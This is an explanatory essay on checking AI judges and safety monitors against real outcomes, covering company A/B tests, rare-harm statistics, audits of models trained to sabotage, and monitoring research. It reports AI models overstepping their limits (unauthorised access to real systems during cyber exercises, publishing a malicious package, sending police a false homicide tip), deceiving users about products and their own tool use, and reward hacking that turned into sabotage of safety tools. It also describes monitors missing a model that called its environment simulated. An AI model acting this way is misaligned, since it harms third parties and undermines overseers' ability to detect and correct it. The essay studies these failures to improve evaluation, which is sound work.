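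The judges achieved this without close agreement with experts. On held-out conversations, four of them matched the majority verdict of three analysts between 73 and 89 percent of the time. An agreement threshold of 85 percent would have rejected three of the four. Such errors matter less when scores are averaged, if they are about equally common in each version.

### The same gain in score, different gains in satisfaction

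Nubank used the same approach for four other agents, and satisfaction rose for all of them. But an agent's gain in judge scores was a poor predictor of its gain in satisfaction.

| Agent | Fall in judges' failure rate (points) | Gain in survey score (points) | Gain in requests settled without a human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery, best versions | about 20 to 25 | 37 | 29 |
| Debt management | 3.5 | 40 | 2.9 |
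| Credit limits | 15.0 and 11.3 on two judges | 4.5 | 7.5 |

For each point that the judges' scores rose, the debt agent's survey score rose by about 11 points and the credit-limit agent's by about a third of a point. Some difference between the ratios is expected, because the agents had different judges and different starting points. Customers who ask about credit limits may also be unhappy with the limit, however well the agent explains it. A company therefore cannot use the relationship it found for one agent to forecast the benefit of improving another.

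For a fifth agent, which explains the bank's products, satisfaction rose by 12.3 points but the share of requests settled without a human fell by 1.5 points. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall to temporary failures in calls to the language model. A judge that scores only finished replies will not detect these failures.

Satisfaction surveys are also an incomplete criterion. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, cite evidence that explicit feedback can be sparse and come mostly from a small group of users, so they check Meta's judges for business agents against carefully audited human labels.

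These judges also separate two causes of failure that a customer cannot tell apart. If an agent can't say whether a shop delivers to a certain address, it may have overlooked the answer, or the shop may never have supplied it. The distinction may not help predict satisfaction, because the customer is equally dissatisfied in both cases. Luo and Gao still want it because it shows whether Meta or the shop has to fix the problem.

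### Relevance ratings and successful searches

Search companies relied on relevance ratings long before they had LLM judges. Raters mark how well each result matches a query, and a formula combines the marks into a score for the page. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed evidence that pages with higher scores help people find what they need. In laboratory studies, page scores generally correlated well with how satisfied searchers said they were. But Turpin and Scholer found that a standard score was unrelated to how long people spent on a task or how many relevant documents they found. Other studies concluded that such scores were invalid, or valid but too insensitive to be useful.

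Ratings have also led researchers to misjudge a major improvement. Links between pages are extremely useful for ranking web search results. But several teams that tried them in the early years of the web track at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, concluded that links did not help and probably made results worse. According to Thomas and colleagues, the tasks and the definition of relevance in those tests did not represent how people used the web.

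Ratings can predict clicks without measuring whether a page is useful. People may click on a result because its title contains the words they typed, and a rater or a language model may mark it as relevant for the same reason. One group of researchers found that simple keyword matching could fool language models, although the models' overall results had looked reasonable.

A stronger comparison uses labels from the people who had the information need. In earlier work by Thomas and others, a language model agreed with searchers' own labels more often than hired human raters did. But even good labels are noisy, since raters given two nearly identical documents and the same need repeat their own verdict only 76 to 85 percent of the time.

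To test evaluators of search results, Dmitriev and Wu assembled many past A/B tests from Microsoft's search engine Bing, including some with bugs known to have hurt users. Specialists reviewed user studies and feedback for each test and decided whether the change had been good or bad for searchers. A new evaluator's judgments should match theirs, and checking this takes little work once the archive exists.

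The company also makes its search engine worse on purpose, for example by weakening spelling correction, and checks whether the evaluator detects the change. The team controls the size of the fault, so it can find the smallest one that the evaluator detects. Both methods require care in measuring what happened to users. Results of A/B tests at Bing differed by 20 percent depending on whether analysts averaged over interactions, sessions or people.

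### Model ratings as the outcome at Pinterest

At Pinterest, relevance ratings from a language model are not a forecast of an A/B test's result but part of the result. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, trained a small model on about 2.6 million human ratings. It rates each search result from 1 to 5, and the page score is

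score = Σ L_k / log₂(1 + k) ÷ Σ 5 / log₂(1 + k).

L_k is the rating of the result in position k, and both sums run over the first 25 results. The first result counts twice as much as the third and nearly five times as much as the 25th. A page of perfect results scores 1.

The model matched the human rating exactly for 73.7 percent of results and was within one point for 91.7 percent. For searches in the United States, the rank correlation between the model's page scores and human page scores was .82. It was only about .61 in France and Germany because most of the training data were in English.

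Cheap ratings let the company sample more searches and balance the sample by topic and popularity. Mainly because of the better sampling, experiments can now detect changes in relevance of 0.25 percent or less, where the minimum used to be 1.3 to 1.5 percent. But Wang and colleagues compared the ratings only with human ratings, so their results don't show whether a 0.25 percent change in the score makes any difference to users.

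Pinterest uses relevance to make sure that results answer the query, instead of relying too heavily on what the user has engaged with in the past. It therefore has a good reason to want a measure that does not depend on behaviour, and predicting engagement better would not necessarily improve that measure.

The company still uses human ratings when an experiment changes the model that ranks results by relevance, to avoid possible bias. At TREC in 2024, Clarke and Dietz showed how such bias can arise. They knew that the organisers were using a particular language-model tool to rate results, so they submitted a system that ordered its results by the tool's ratings. As they expected, it scored well, because its ranking and the evaluation relied on the same judgments.

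### Rewarding a system for what users do

A developer can also train a system directly on users' behaviour, without a judge. The reward then comes from people with real needs, but it is still a surrogate, and the system can learn to raise it in ways that don't help them.

It helps that Netflix records early exits as well as starts, because a misleading synopsis can lead more people to start a show but leave fewer watching. Suppose Netflix shows each of two synopses to 1,000 members. With the accurate one, 100 start the show and 10 soon stop, leaving 90 watching. With the misleading one, 130 start and 50 soon stop, leaving 80. A model rewarded only for starts would learn to write misleading synopses, and the results of an A/B test that measured only starts would look like an improvement.

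Thomas and colleagues argue that three products became substantially worse because the user signals they relied on differed from what really mattered. They report that Netflix once optimised its recommendations for clicks, which did not achieve its goal of retaining subscribers. They also say that Facebook's use of engagement data led to radicalisation, and that OpenAI's update to GPT-4o was sycophantic because it relied on approval from real users. They chose these cases because they went wrong, so the cases do not show how often training on user behaviour fails.

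A team that trains a model on starts should judge it by something else, such as whether members are still subscribed three months later. Like SIOP, Thomas and colleagues recommend using several measures, and they want these to be as different as possible so that they don't share the same faults.

Kong and colleagues suggest using a judge as a reward model to train the system that writes Netflix's explanations. Training would improve the explanations' style while holding the essential requirements at a fixed standard. Netflix would then need a new A/B test, because in the existing one the judges only filtered and corrected explanations.

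### Published successes and commercial goals

Companies decide which of their tests to publish. Suppose 20 companies each run one A/B test with a judge that picks at random. The judge's choice will win in about ten of the tests. If only those ten companies publish, readers will find ten successes and no failures. Thomas and colleagues describe a related problem in search research, where selection favours papers with weak baselines or lucky results.

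Company employees wrote the Netflix, Amazon and Nubank studies, all of which report favourable results. The results may still be correct, and some of the effects are far too large to be chance, but the studies cannot show how often judges fail in deployed products. Schultzberg's analysis of headline tests, which used a public archive instead of a company's own judge and product, produced a very weak result.

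A company could provide better evidence by recording the judge's prediction before every A/B test and publishing all the predictions. Liu and colleagues plan to do part of this at Amazon by running their judge continuously in the background and comparing its preferences with the results of later tests.

Even a complete list would only show whether a judge predicts what the company measures. A click on a beauty product shows interest, but the customer may regret the purchase. A parent may buy a matchmaking subscription without their child finding a partner. Other measures are closer to what benefits the user. For example, a bank and its customer both gain when the customer finds out where a missing card is without waiting for staff.

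The result for Nubank's debt agent, which offers customers with overdue loans a choice of instalment plans, is harder to interpret. Its survey score rose by 40 points, but customers answered the survey straight after the conversation, before they could know whether they would be able to keep up the payments.

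## Outcomes that are rare, delayed or harmful

Nubank could learn within months whether its customers kept up their payments, but a developer checking a safety judge often has no such record to wait for. A safety judge is an evaluator that flags outputs or actions that could do serious harm, such as advice that encourages a suicidal user to act, or an AI agent breaking into someone's computer. Such events may be so rare that a large sample contains none, and some cause harm slowly. The developer also can't release a random share of the flagged outputs to see what happens, as the online shop could with its refund replies.

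### One real case in 106 flags

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a judge catches 95 percent of harmful conversations and clears 99 percent of harmless ones. A million conversations would then give these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or about one in 106. As in the example of offensive replies, a judge that never flagged anything would be right more often, in 99.99 percent of conversations rather than 99 percent. The validity coefficient again depends on the share of conversations that are harmful. The judge's verdicts would correlate .94 with the truth on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, but only .09 in ordinary use.

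Whether it is acceptable for only one in 106 flagged conversations to be harmful depends on what happens after a flag. Staff who read every flagged conversation would find 95 percent of all harmful conversations by reading about 1 percent of the traffic. But if the system automatically ended each flagged conversation, it would cut off 105 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

A second judge could recheck the flags. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first judge's, 90 harmful and 100 harmless conversations would remain, so nearly half of the flags would be right. But AI judges tend to share errors. If the second judge repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, only about one flag in 57 would be right.

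The five missed cases are much harder to study than the false alarms. Staff can read all the flagged conversations, but a random sample of 10,000 unflagged ones would have only about a 5 percent chance of including a missed case. To measure the share of harmful cases that a judge catches, a team needs many of them. If the judge caught 95 of 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share would run from about 89 to 98 percent. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, finding 100 harmful cases means checking about a million conversations by some method other than the judge.

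### Samples without a single case

A developer may instead want to show that a harm is rarer than some limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no case in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to .05 gives

n = ln(.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

A developer that checks about 300,000 conversations and finds no harmful ones can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harmful conversations is below 1 in 100,000. In a product with 100 million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 harmful ones daily.

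The calculation assumes the check finds every case. If a judge does the checking and catches only half the cases, the same clean result shows only that the rate is below 2 in 100,000.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used a stricter version in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT after the release of GPT-5.4. They assumed that their automated audit would notice a new kind if the sample contained at least ten examples, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The audit found none in about 700,000 sampled answers. Under these assumptions, they could rule out any new kind that occurred in more than about 2.9 answers per 100,000, a rate that would put 20 examples in the sample on average. This conclusion depends on the ten-example assumption, for which they had limited evidence, mainly that the audit could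 detect one fairly common fault in an earlier model. They also point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### Models with planted faults

Researchers can obtain enough bad cases by training models to misbehave in known ways. They then test whether an evaluator finds the misbehaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses such models because the truth about naturally arising misbehaviour is often unknown.

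Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it from auditors (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). An automated agent tested these and two harmless models with about 700 different starting instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to read the results, and classified all five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 tries, but the researcher also found clear examples of sabotage by all three saboteurs.

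The automated agent on its own exposed only one of them. It had scored individual conversations almost perfectly and described the sabotage in its notes. But all five models often behaved badly in minor ways, so the evidence disappeared when the agent averaged thousands of scores. Averaging is useful for measuring a support agent's general quality, but it hides problems when a handful of conversations matter more than all the rest.

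Success at finding one set of planted faults may not carry over even to another set. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or inventing citations, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour with four training procedures, which gave 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Averaged over the tools it could use, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on models from the easiest procedure and 22.2 percent on models from the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The best tool raised success across all the models from 35.5 to 58.0 percent, but no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest group.

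All 56 models had a planted fault, so these figures measure detection but not false alarms. An agent with ten guesses can succeed even if nine are wrong, but a developer auditing a new model would have to investigate the wrong guesses too. The researchers also tested whether each tool's output contained evidence of the fault, and this proved a poor surrogate for the tool's usefulness. Some tools did well on that test but gave the agent little help in identifying the fault. For a model that faked solutions to impossible coding problems, one tool's output pointed to features of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

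Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported natural faults that it had not predicted from its audits. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The company writes that its pre-release testing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

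The incidents are consistent with the result with the three saboteurs. Those models misbehaved in ordinary coding work, which the audit covered, whereas Anthropic had never tested an exercise that showed some signs of being simulated and others of being real. A planted-fault study shows whether an evaluator recognises a fault once the tests provoke it, but finding a natural fault also requires someone to think of the situation that provokes it.

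### Rates predicted before release

Ordinary conversations provide many test situations that evaluators don't have to invent. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. They then used GPT-5 to check the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was their forecast for the new model after release. Once the model was released, they used GPT-5 to check real conversations in the same way. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised the forecasts before looking at the results, although they improved the method after the model had come out.

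They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. Across three releases, both methods applied to 13 cases in which a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the usual tests in seven. Three of the usual tests' six failures concerned extremist content. No model had produced any in those tests, so the tests predicted no change.

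Predicted and measured rates had a correlation of .91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how accurate the predictions were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is .88. Using the previous model's rates as the forecast, which takes no extra work, gives .87. In the planned statistical test, the simulation did no better overall than this baseline, though it was closer for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially.

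The correlation between predicted and actual *changes* is more informative. Again calculated from the published rates, it is .39 across the 20 kinds and .73 without "calculator hacking". In this fault, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the measured rate was 35.2, so the previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they expect to reduce. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without these differences.

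The same AI grader produced both the forecast and the outcome, so the study tests whether the simulation resembles real use, not whether the grader is right. Suppose a fault occurs in 5 of every 100,000 answers, and the grader catches four of the five but also flags ten harmless answers. The measured rate would be 14 per 100,000 both before and after release, and the forecast would look perfect although the true rate is about a third as high. OpenAI had checked its graders before using them here, but when faults are this rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the grader flags only a tiny share of harmless answers.

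Outside researchers can make rougher forecasts without the company's records. OpenAI had its models answer prompts from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. The rates of misbehaviour in these answers had a correlation of .65 with the rates in real use, and 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. The predictions are accurate enough to separate common faults from very rare ones, but too rough to show whether a new model is twice as safe as the last.

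### Incidents and what the monitors caught

When harm occurs, developers can check whether their evaluators had flagged it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, or got around limits in their own web tool. The company judged that these cases had minimal effect.

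During an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form to the Philadelphia police with a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the tip was dated July 18 and the police system marked it as spam. The police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

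The model's instructions had banned creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A judge that checked only for breaches of these rules might have passed the false tip, and so might human raters using the same list.

Anthropic later tested several monitors on the records of the more serious incidents. The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse in cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents the company studied in depth, and those in one of its coding products would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning also caught two of the three, but that success rate doesn't reflect the severity of the one it missed, the Mythos 5 incident, which worried the company most. The model had repeatedly stated that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

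Some of these monitors are newer than the incidents, so developers may have designed them with those incidents in mind, and the results may overstate how well they will catch new incidents. Catching past incidents also doesn't show how often a monitor raises false alarms, since one that blocked every action would have caught all three.

The search for incidents also tested an evaluator. A first scan of about 141,000 records found three incidents, but it left out some records from models with internet access, which later turned out to include a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records. A first stage passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and the scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but a scan that catches only 47 percent of incidents would still find all four 5 percent of the time. These four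 may also have been easier to find than any that remain, since earlier searches had found them.

Public registers are less useful for calculating rates because each entry, such as OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), documents an event that someone noticed and reported. Registers omit occasions when nothing went wrong and harms that nobody traced to an AI system. They can therefore show that a judge missed a particular event, but not how often it misses such events.

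### Feedback after the consequences

Some harms are common enough to count but appear only after the user has acted on the advice. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trains better if evaluators see the consequences before they give feedback.

In their main experiment, a chatbot advised a simulated customer on which of three products to buy. The chatbot could see every product's features and the customer could not. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and also acted as the evaluator, choosing one conversation from each pair. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on these choices. In one condition the evaluator chose straight after the conversation. In the other it first received some information about how the purchase had turned out.

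The researchers measured the real benefit without asking for an opinion. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if two televisions had the required 8K resolution and cost $1,000 and $1,250, a customer who bought the more expensive one scored .80.

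With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero, leaving the average customer worse off than if they had bought nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Satisfaction and real benefit both rose when feedback came after the simulated purchase. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice, and Liang and colleagues report that hindsight feedback also did better in a study with human participants.

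Their explanation is that immediate feedback depends on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot can inflate. A simulated outcome depends on what the customer buys and what the product is really like, so the chatbot cannot improve the outcome by making the product sound better. The researchers argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as its errors do not depend on what the chatbot said. Training would then give the chatbot no incentive to mislead the customer, though it could still learn to recommend the wrong product.

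Shopping suits this method because a table of features shows whether the purchase was a mistake. A developer applying it to Nubank's debt agent would have to simulate whether a borrower who accepts an instalment plan will lose a job or fall ill. It may be better there to wait for real repayments and use them to check the judge, even if they arrive too late for training.

### Harmful conversations that users like

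Users may approve of a conversation that harms them even when nobody has trained the model to win their approval. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai for signs that the AI could weaken users' judgment or control over their lives. In some, the model agreed with a user's belief that they were being persecuted. In others, it passed firm moral judgment on someone the user had described, or wrote entire personal messages that the user seemed to send unchanged.

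Severe potential for this kind of harm appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though it was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with greater potential for harm. A safety judge that correctly gave these conversations low scores would therefore correlate negatively with those ratings, and a team using the ratings to validate the judge might reject it.

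The study measured the *potential* for harm from the text of conversations and did not track what happened to users afterward. Some may have sent the suggested message and been glad they did. Because severe cases are rare, even a low error rate could also distort the results. If one conversation in 2,000 had severe potential and the classification wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless conversations, about half of the reported cases would be errors. These ordinary conversations would dilute the flagged group, so the true difference in approval could be larger than the measured one.

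A better test would be to ask consenting users weeks later whether they regretted acting on the advice. Researchers could also ask other people who were affected, such as the partner who received the message.

### Whether mild failures predict severe ones

A common objection to outcome checks is that they come too late for the worst harms. If a company learns that its judge was faulty from a catastrophe, the damage is already done, and one catastrophe is only one data point. The usual reply is to count near misses and milder failures, which are more frequent and less damaging. Anthropic argues that once researchers can point to a concrete failure, such as an agent altering records, developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

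The reply is strongest when a severe harm requires several things to go wrong at once. In the cybersecurity incidents, the exercise had to be connected to the internet by mistake and the model had to act recklessly. Suppose that one exercise in 1,000 is wrongly connected, and that the model then attacks a real system 30 percent of the time. The overall rate is 3 in 10,000. A team could estimate the 30 percent from 300 simulated runs, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, without giving a model access to a real system. It could count the faulty connections separately.

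But the model has to behave in the simulation as it would in reality. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

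There is some evidence that mild failures predict severe ones of the same kind. Anthropic traces the incidents to reckless pursuit of a task and biased reasoning about the evidence, and it had described milder forms of both in earlier reports. One model had searched for users' credentials, and another had rationalized its decision to fix prices in a simulated business. Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on later tests of these tendencies. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

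However, these links are easier to see once the severe failure has happened. Developers report many mild faults, and to know how well these predict severe failures, we would need to count those that never led to anything worse. If earlier reports had described 50 mild faults and two had later taken a severe form, 4 percent of the warnings would have been right. After the incidents, Anthropic also designed some of the tests on which Mythos 5 did badly, so those tests did not predict the incidents.

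One kind of failure can also be a poor predictor of another. Williams and colleagues reported that lying about tool use rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 answers between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while false claims to be working in the background fell from 16 to 8. Both are untrue statements by a model about its own activity, yet a team that used the trend in one to predict the other would have got the direction wrong.

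A count of near misses is a surrogate for severe harms, so the two have to change together when the developer changes the system. Suppose a model causes 1,000 near misses and ten severe failures a year, and a new filter stops half the near misses. If the filter recognises only clumsy attempts, all ten severe failures may continue. A team could test for this by planting faults of different severity and checking whether the filter catches the severe ones at least as often as the mild ones.
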